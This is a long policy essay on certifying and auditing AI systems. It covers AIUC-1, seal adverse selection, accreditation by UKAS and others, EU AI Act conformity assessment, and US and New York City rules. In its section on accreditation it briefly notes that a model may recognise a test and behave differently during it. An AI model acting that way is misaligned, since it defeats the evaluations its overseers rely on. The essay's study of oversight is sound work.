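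The more serious worry is that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks, in which AIUC's team also helps the company find and close gaps before the audit. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 would prohibit a certifier of management systems from giving such help. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would pay for the failures of agents they insure. This incentive is real, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and losses that the policy covers.

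Other organisations have begun to recognise the scheme. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance let certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in October to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Companies also announce their certificates, as the accounting-software firm BlackLine did (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements show interest in the scheme, but not how many companies are certified.

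### When certified sites were worse

A voluntary mark can do worse than tell buyers nothing. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million of the most visited sites with and without it. To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

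| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4 percent) |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5 percent) |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's clients ran complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, and the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness.

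The study did not test whether TRUSTe had broken its own rules, which placed no limit on email volume or on spyware in downloads. A site could therefore send its users hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal. But users mostly read the seal as a general sign of decency, so the mismatch between the seal and a site's conduct mattered to them.

Certification can attract less trustworthy applicants through adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop that customers already trust. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, so its seal was not hard to get. Few sites lost it, and one count found two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

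Edelman also traced the decline over time, assuming that a site's later behaviour was a fair guide to its earlier behaviour. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. The early members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without rescuing the seal. A mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if good products carry it more often than bad ones:

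$$P(\text{mark} \mid \text{good}) > P(\text{mark} \mid \text{bad})$$

The share of good or bad products that carry a mark is the share whose makers apply multiplied by the share of applicants that pass. Suppose 20 percent of good products apply and 95 percent of those pass, so 19 percent of good products carry the mark. Among bad products, 50 percent apply and half of those pass, so 25 percent carry it. If nine products in ten are good overall, only 87 percent of the marked ones are good, compared with 91 percent of the unmarked. Buyers would therefore do slightly better to avoid the mark, even though the certifier rejects half the bad applicants and only 5 percent of the good ones. If nothing else changed, the certifier would have to reject more than 62 percent of bad applicants before marked products were more likely to be good than unmarked ones.

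BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better in Edelman's data. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and only 3 of the seal's 287 sites (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, however, the advantage over uncertified ones was not statistically significant. Strict checks can also leave a voluntary mark with too few participants to survive. BBBOnLine applications took a long time to process, and the programme later closed to new applicants because few sites had joined.

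### Why the UL mark is different

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical goods in Chicago in 1894, with money from insurers who were paying for electrical fires. Its mark on an American kettle means UL has tested samples of that design against a published safety standard. UL's inspectors then visit the factory without notice, usually several times a year, and check that the kettles coming off the line match the design that passed. If they don't, the manufacturer has to correct them or leave off the mark. An inspection like this at PIP would have had a much better chance of finding the wrong silicone.

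Manufacturers pay UL, just as websites paid TRUSTe and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland. The UL case differs mainly in who applies. Large American retailers, insurers and local electrical inspectors commonly expect a mark from UL or a recognised competitor, so careful and careless manufacturers alike have to seek one. When nearly everyone applies, the application rates in the formula cancel out, and buyers can learn something from the mark as long as good products pass more often than bad ones.

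This argument rests on how the scheme works. Edelman's comparison would be hard to repeat for kettles, because big shops stock few without a mark.

Like the early UL, the organisation behind AIUC-1 has insurance money at stake. It also repeats its tests. But vendors still choose whether to apply and which agent to submit, so the mark will become more informative if large buyers demand it for the specific agent they are buying. If the only vendors who apply are those whose trustworthiness is in doubt, the mark could become a sign of lower trustworthiness, as TRUSTe's seal did.

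### Certificates for products that change every week

If the manufacturer of the X-ray software releases an update every Monday, a certificate for version 3.2 is out of date within a week. Testing all 52 releases a year would be expensive, and a release could fail by chance even if the software had not got worse. If the true detection rate stayed at 94 percent and a laboratory tested each release on 500 new cases of collapsed lung with a pass mark of 92 percent, at least one release would fail in roughly three years out of four.

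A laboratory can reduce the role of luck by running the old and new versions on the same X-rays, which the manufacturer must never see, and looking only at the images on which the versions disagree. If version 3.3 misses 12 collapses that version 3.2 flagged, and flags 2 that version 3.2 missed, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1 percent of the time.

Surveillance at fixed intervals costs less, but faults are found later. With quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, testers see one in 13 releases of a product updated weekly, and a new fault is present for six or seven weeks on average before the next test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Yearly surveillance of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show whether staff still follow the procedure for changes, but it does not include new measurements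 of the product.

A scheme can also name in advance the events that require a new evaluation, such as a new model, a different threshold, an unfamiliar type of X-ray machine or a serious incident. (American regulators let makers of medical devices agree with them beforehand on a plan for some changes.) The rule has to require a comparison of each release with the version the laboratory tested, not only with the previous release. If every weekly update lowers the share of collapsed lungs that the software finds by a tenth of a percentage point, no single update looks important, but after a year the share has fallen by about 5 percentage points. According to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard yet fully covers this kind of drift when developers retrain a model.

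Some triggers lie outside the certified company's control, such as an unannounced change to the model underlying a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, propose listing the assumptions that audit findings depend on and having the findings lapse automatically when an assumption fails. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, reassess after new releases and incidents, and use software to monitor fast-changing parts of a system. For the chatbot, one assumption would be that it still runs on the exact version of the supplier's model that was audited. To learn of a change, the company would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce it, or a daily set of test questions that would reveal it.

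An expiry date guards against changes that no trigger covers, such as a gradual shift in a hospital's patient population. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. The longer period is easier to justify for ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a management system, and a company's practices usually change more slowly than its software.

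Buyers need a way to check whether a certificate is still valid, because a logo can stay on a website for years after the certifier has withdrawn its approval. A certification scheme therefore needs a public register that shows each certificate's current status, its scope and the certified version of the product. A hospital manager, for example, can then compare the certified version with the version number on a radiologist's screen.

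## Accreditation: who checks the evaluators

A hospital manager can look up a certificate in a public register and still not know whether the certifier did its work well. Accreditation is meant to provide that assurance by formally recognizing that an evaluator is competent and impartial. In most fields, anyone may sell evaluations without it. An unaccredited evaluator may be excellent, but a buyer cannot easily tell.

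### How an accreditation body assesses a certifier

Suppose a certification body applies to UKAS, the British accreditation body, for accreditation to certify AI management systems. UKAS's assessors first read the applicant's documents, such as its rules for choosing auditors, setting the length of an audit and keeping advice separate from certification. Then they visit its office, open client files and question the staff. In the file on the X-ray manufacturer, they might check whether anyone on the audit team understood image recognition, and whether the person who granted the certificate had taken no part in the audit.

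The assessors also watch the certifier's auditors work at a client, which accreditation bodies call a witnessed assessment. They may, for example, see the auditors accept five change records picked by the manufacturer instead of choosing the records themselves, as they should. The documents in the office would probably not reveal this.

Someone who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant accreditation. The accreditation body publishes a schedule that lists exactly what the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited to measure leakage current in kettles may also test X-ray software, but it must not present that test as accredited. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, assessors must return at least every two years and repeat the full assessment at least every five years.

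Witnessed assessments are expensive, so assessors attend very few audits. If a certifier is careless in one audit out of ten, an assessor who watches two audits has only a 19 percent chance of seeing a careless one. The real chance is lower, because auditors take more care when someone is watching. Files are better for detecting carelessness, since the certifier completed them before it knew which ones the assessors would open. If the carelessness shows in the files, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one careless audit.

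Accreditation assessors watch a laboratory carry out tests and review its results in proficiency tests. Proficiency tests are hardly available for AI because so few interlaboratory comparisons exist.

### How one certificate serves many countries

Accreditation bodies check each other through peer evaluation. A team from several foreign accreditation bodies examines UKAS's procedures and watches its assessors at work, typically every four years. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The worldwide arrangement now belongs to Global Accreditation Cooperation, formed by the merger of ILAC and the IAF.

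A single multilateral arrangement spares 20 countries from negotiating 190 separate agreements between pairs. It also saves the X-ray manufacturer money, because a British certifier can audit it once. A hospital in Rotterdam can rely on the resulting certificate because the Dutch accreditation body recognizes the accreditations granted by UKAS, its British counterpart.

Peer evaluation has the same weakness as two AI developers testing each other's models, because each evaluator will later be evaluated in turn. Mixed teams and collective decisions reduce the temptation to be lenient. EU law also reduces it by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing. In the United States, by contrast, several accreditation bodies compete for clients.

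Recognition of competence also doesn't give an evaluator legal authority. British notified bodies lost the right to carry out assessments required by EU law when the UK left the single market, although their staff were as competent as before.

### What UKAS has accredited for AI

UKAS was developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems in July 2024, according to a news list from BMTA, the British association of measurement and testing organisations. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for those systems, was published seven months earlier. UKAS formed a technical advisory committee to define good certification, contracted specialists, and witnessed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. The first seven candidates were ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK.

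BSI was the first body to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, together with one from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, though many accounts date it to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) appeared. BMTA calls it the world's first such accreditation, while UKAS says only that BSI was the first to meet the requirements "under the UKAS process". ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation.

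BSI (2026) then obtained a third accreditation, from the American body ANAB, in March 2026. If mutual recognition worked perfectly, UKAS's accreditation would have been enough. BSI says ANAB's accreditation will give the American market confidence, which suggests that buyers still prefer an accreditation body they know.

In August 2026 UKAS also accredited PECB, a body that certifies people, to issue certificates to lead implementers and lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). The two schemes cover management systems, although PECB describes the lead implementers and auditors as people "implementing and auditing AI systems". PECB also sells training, and ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality that the body has to control.

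The table compares these accreditations with the other kinds of evaluation that a hospital might want.

| Activity | Standard for the evaluator | Question about the X-ray software | Do these UKAS accreditations cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Does the manufacturer manage its AI work as ISO/IEC 42001 requires? | Yes |
| Certifying people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Does this auditor know ISO/IEC 42001? | Yes, in PECB's two schemes |
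| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | What share of collapsed lungs does version 3.2 flag? | No |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Did anyone test version 3.3 before release? | No |
| Certifying products | ISO/IEC 17065 | Does version 3.2 meet the 92 percent requirement? | No |

UKAS's accreditation confirms that BSI is competent to judge how the manufacturer manages its work, but neither that accreditation nor the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires anyone to count the patient collapses that the product misses. A buyer who wants an accredited test should look for that test on a laboratory's schedule of accreditation.

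Accreditation for AI began with management systems largely because a standard for them existed. Assessors need a requirement or a method to judge an evaluator against, and most methods for testing AI products are still drafts.

Certifiers present accreditation as a way to keep out bad competitors. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, an automation trade site's version of BSI's news, warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI gains from that argument, but the worry is reasonable. In September 2025, the UK government found that people could already buy certificates of competence in AI assurance, but that the quality of these certificates was hard to establish and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. PECB's accreditation has since begun to fill that gap.

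### Certifying people, processes or firms

The UK government counted 524 companies in its AI assurance market in 2024, employing about 12,500 people. Its 2025 roadmap compares three ways to improve the quality of their work, but leaves out the certification of AI products.

One way to check evaluators is to certify or register individuals. Certification shows that someone has learned a subject, while registration means that a professional body has checked their skills and experience against its standards, as with dentists. Firms could then show clients that they employ qualified people. However, most of the courses and qualifications this requires don't exist yet. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train auditors in-house and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

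The government could also have chosen to certify assurance processes, such as a firm's method for auditing bias. Clients would know what they were buying, and two firms using the same certified process should work in much the same way. But many assurance jobs combine several processes to suit one client. Certification is also slow. A survey cited in the roadmap found that approval under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for IT security, took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. The government's best argument against this option is that a certificate could make a method look settled when it isn't.

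The remaining option was to accredit assurance firms. This could build on UKAS and give firms access to foreign markets, but "AI assurance" covers too many services for one set of requirements, and few standards existed to accredit firms against.

The government put individuals first because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It also thought it was too early to regulate the profession, and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills before any certification scheme. It suggested starting with auditors, whose work is better established than the rest of AI assurance.

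The roadmap's reasoning concerns feasibility, and it offers no evidence that qualified people produce more accurate assurance. Credentials help when an evaluator lacks knowledge, but do much less when the evaluator has a reason to overlook problems. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were qualified and still filed false reports. Credentials would have been more useful at the Blakely peanut plant, where the auditor didn't know that peanuts can carry salmonella.

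Credentials can also exclude good auditors. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, supports certifying auditors but warns that strict or concentrated credentialing could artificially limit their number. It suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Outsiders could then judge an audit by its methods.

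### What the British consortium has produced

The government launched the promised consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. An industry group led by the trade association techUK advises the consortium.

In its first year the consortium is to write:

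- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who accept it
- requirements on the information that evaluators need from clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls the code, the skills framework and the information requirements building blocks for a later certification scheme, probably beginning with auditors.

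The consortium has announced plans and members but no finished framework or code. On 24 September its work was still described as something to come. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which Emma Logan of BCS said the consortium would "help build some of the foundations" of an emerging profession. The work isn't late, as the first year runs until June 2027. According to the headlines in BCS's *Government policy*, a new government took office within about a month of the launch and reorganised the technology departments, but Logan's speech suggests that the project survived.

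Some members have a stake in the result. BSI sells AI audits and is helping to define the skills that auditors need. BCS, which already awards professional titles in IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose that route.

### The EU AI Office's scoring of evaluators

The EU has taken a different approach for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of these models, wants to score the outside evaluators they hire. It wants to do this because, when it judges whether a developer has complied with the Act, it has to decide how far to trust the evaluations the developer submits.

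The office held an online workshop on its proposal on 15 July 2026, with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) based selection on a record of evaluating such models or prominent writing on the subject. Many of the people best placed to comment on the scores were therefore likely to receive a score themselves later. The proposed requirements don't apply to experts the Commission itself appoints to evaluate a model.

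According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and have the skills to evaluate systemic risks. They should also be independent, meaning free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

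Participants were positive overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office responded at the workshop and in writing, and describes its answers as current views that may change.

Financial independence is hard to score because influence takes many forms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says leading AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, do other significant business with those organisations, or base their payment on what they find. An assessor can check each of these conditions in contracts and accounts.

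Other kinds of influence are harder to detect. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's earlier standard, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In one hypothetical example, the company under evaluation offers an evaluator four times their current salary, which gives the evaluator a strong reason to be lenient before any money changes hands. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access, which a developer can withhold after a bad report. These cases would also be a good test of the AI Office's criteria.

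If the office added the scores for qualification and independence together, an evaluator could make up for a lack of independence with strong qualifications. With up to ten points for each, a highly qualified evaluator that belongs to the developer might score ten and two, and an adequately qualified independent one six and six. Both would have 12 points, though only the second is a third party. The office could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each criterion.

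The think tank interface has asked the AI Office to go further and run a clear accreditation scheme for its network of evaluators. A score can help an official decide how much weight to give an evaluation. Under such a scheme, assessors would also watch evaluators at work and return to check on them, and the office could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

### Existing accreditation or a new overseer

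UKAS, the TIC Council and the AIQI Consortium want to extend the existing accreditation system to AI, which can be done without first passing a law. The system already has assessors, procedures and mutual recognition, and the UKAS project shows that it can cover a new subject.

Brundage and colleagues want a dedicated body to oversee the auditors of leading AI developers. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of listed companies, subject to government approval, inspects their work, and punishes violations. An equivalent for AI would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. As a private body, it could pay more than a government department, which would help it compete with audit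 firms and AI companies for the same experts.

The strongest objection to relying on existing accreditation is that it works best where a field has settled methods. An accreditation body can establish that an evaluator follows a recognised method competently, but for leading AI models the methods themselves are often in doubt, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Accreditation could then make a weak method look credible and discourage evaluators from changing it. Accreditation is also slow. UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 almost two years after the standard came out, and Brundage and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can change within months.

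Accreditation bodies also have limited powers. PECB's notice describes UKAS as "not a regulating, policing, monitoring or standards-defining body". UKAS can suspend a certifier's accreditation, but it can't fine the certifier, write a missing test method or make an AI developer give access to its files.

A new overseer could rewrite its standards faster, but it would still have to find methods that work. The strongest objection is that the people it oversees could capture it. There are so few outside evaluators of the leading models that the overseer would have to recruit from the firms it inspects, and its staff could expect to return to them. The PCAOB has had this problem even though auditing is a much larger profession. The accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let it revise those files beforehand.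 American regulators fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

To reduce the risk of capture, Brundage and colleagues would give the overseer several sources of funding, transparent rules on conflicts of interest and many board members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controlled the overseer. This is sensible, but it makes the overseer harder to create, because those governments would first have to agree. Even with American law behind it, the PCAOB has struggled abroad, and it did not get full access to inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022.

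Brundage and colleagues accept that the necessary laws may take time. Until then, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on independent watchdogs that publish reports on audit quality at least quarterly. Those reports would cover whether audits contain enough detail for others to repeat them, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and whether assessments meet AEF-1. The value of the last measure depends on the quality of AEF-1, so Bak-Coleman's criticisms apply here too.

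Despite their different labels, the two plans overlap. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme, with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their credentialed staff and their quality management, and UKAS already knows how to assess much of this. Once there is a standard method, existing accreditation seems the better choice for a laboratory that tests X-ray software from dozens of manufacturers. The case for an overseer is stronger for the few frontier AI companies, because their auditors work with secret information that customers cannot check.

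Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an overseer could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and would test whether the auditor's findings were right as well as whether the auditor had followed procedure. An accreditation body could ask for this too, but only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can give the second auditor access.

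## When the law requires an outside evaluator

Few AI laws force companies to give outside evaluators access. Even the EU's AI Act lets providers do their own assessments of many systems it classes as high-risk before putting them on sale.

### The AI Act's three routes

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires a third party to assess, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Article 43 sets out how a high-risk system must be assessed before it goes on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article's current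 wording.

Under internal control, the lightest route, nobody outside the company has to see the evidence of compliance before the system goes on sale. The provider itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking.

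On the second route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model itself only when other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

The third route, which the X-ray software takes, is the procedure in existing product law with the AI Act's requirements added. EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The same body would now also check things like data quality and human oversight, with the access just described.

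A tool that ranks job applicants by scoring their CVs is high-risk under the Act but needs no third-party assessment. Employment is one of the Annex III areas, and the provider can't argue that the tool is too minor to count as high-risk, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk. However, the Act prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics.

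| | X-ray software | Job-screening tool | Face-recognition system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Medical device that needs a third party | Employment use | Biometric use |
| Route | Medical-device procedure plus the AI Act's requirements | Internal control | Notified body, or internal control if the provider fully applies harmonised standards |
| Third party before sale | Yes | No | Yes, until the standards exist |
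| Rules apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

A provider of a biometric AI system must use a notified body when harmonised standards are missing or when it has not fully applied them. Oddly, this makes outside assessment compulsory when the assessor has the least to measure against, and optional once standards exist and the provider applies them in full. Legislators treated the notified body more as a substitute for standards than as a check on the provider's honesty.

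The Act spares the other Annex III areas from third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". The stated reason is that existing certifiers had experience with product safety, while a recruitment tool poses different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend the requirement later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. At present, no certifier could be designated to assess systems in those areas. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 lists the codes that define what a notified body may assess, and the only Annex III codes are for biometric systems.

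Whichever assessment route a provider takes, it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change not foreseen in the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The higher threshold in version 3.3 of the X-ray software would probably count. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance do not count.

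### A shortage of notified bodies

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year, partly because standards were late and member states were slow to prepare. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gained time.

If the manufacturer lawfully sells the first copy of its X-ray software in July 2028, before the requirement takes effect, it can keep selling that design without an AI Act assessment until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Frequent updates will eventually end the exemption for most software, but until then a manufacturer has a reason to put off major improvements.

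No notified body appears to have been designated for AI when legislators agreed the amendments. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, explained at the time that designation could begin only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association had already warned that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from quick designation, but the dates support its warning. If designation starts in early 2027, less than two years remain to designate the bodies and then assess every AI medical device that needs it.

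Notified bodies for medical devices and other products may temporarily assess AI under their existing designation, provided their independence and competence have already been checked against some of the Act's rules. They must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. This gives manufacturers access to evaluators in the meantime, though a body experienced in assessing hip implants may have few staff who can judge a training set.

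Notified bodies have a conflict of interest, and adding more of them would not remove it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), a journal article, notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers. TÜV Rheinland had the same relationship with the breast-implant maker PIP. The 2026 amendments make one small exception. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment, the Commission takes charge of the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses the body. The exception leaves out medical devices and other regulated products, so in practice it covers little besides biometric systems.

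### What twenty jurisdictions require

The EU is unusual in requiring outside evaluators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, surveys rules for general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the UK. It leaves out the United States and China because it covers only jurisdictions that are not home to a developer of the most capable models.

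Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each law, guideline, strategy or bill concerned general-purpose AI, which left 101 documents. From these they extracted every provision that directs someone to test a model or system, or to check a claim about it, and specifies what to measure. They recorded one entry per section of a document, used AI for much of the extraction, and had outside experts check the results for each country.

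They found 136 such provisions. Ninety specify self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap because some provisions offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those bind the company that built the model, one in the AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework law. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not require an outside evaluator.

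The count reflects what legislators and officials write about more than what companies must do. A long guideline with many sections adds more entries than a short statute, and 13 of Australia's 25 provisions come from one state, New South Wales. The paper is also a draft, and its summary table lists an evaluation provision for Taiwan that, according to the text, does not exist. But such errors are too small to close the gap between 90 and 30, and the shortage of binding law is even greater.

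Countries that do require independent evaluators have mostly borrowed the requirement from finance or data protection. The clearest case is the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws. Its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies. Under a 2026 framework, the commissioner uses that power to accredit certifiers, who assess AI systems. Schwab and colleagues call this the most explicit third-party certification scheme in their sample. The scheme is mandatory in form, but it only creates duties to assess. The conditions a certifier checks, such as whether people keep control of the system, come from the zone's 2023 data protection regulations.

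Borrowing an accreditation system from an older law gets a scheme running quickly, since the accrediting authority and its powers already exist, but it limits the scheme to what that law covers. A data protection commissioner, for example, has no obvious reason to ask whether a model helps people make weapons.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed outside assessment more often than they have required it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the audit requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model,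 they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and they may report that none were.

SB 53 relies on public disclosure and incident reports. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

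Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers voluntary certification by state-approved private organisations, which would help protect them in lawsuits over injuries. This resembles the presumption of conformity in EU law and creates a similar danger, because the legal protection gives developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

The main proposals in Congress in late 2026 rely on government evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.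 None had become law by early December. These evaluators would be second parties, but they would not depend on the developer's fees or goodwill.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A law can require a developer to admit an auditor without ensuring that the auditor has a reliable method.

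### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough to judge the mandate. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

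The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires a measurement but sets no minimum ratio or other decision rule, so an employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. But a rejected woman could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

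*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) covers the law's first months. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart.

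The city department that enforces the law could have found out more, but it made little effort. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

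The law was weak because employers decided whether it applied to them, and enforcers waited for complaints from people who had no means of knowing that a tool had rejected them. Small fines don't explain the result. The law allows $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year's use could cost far more than an audit. Few audits became public, so there is little evidence about their quality.

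### Market surveillance of AI

New York's city department carried out a form of market surveillance. In the EU, market surveillance is the only outside check on a job-screening tool. It is also a second check on the X-ray software, because a certificate does not bind the authorities. They can order changes to a system that meets every requirement if it still puts people at risk.

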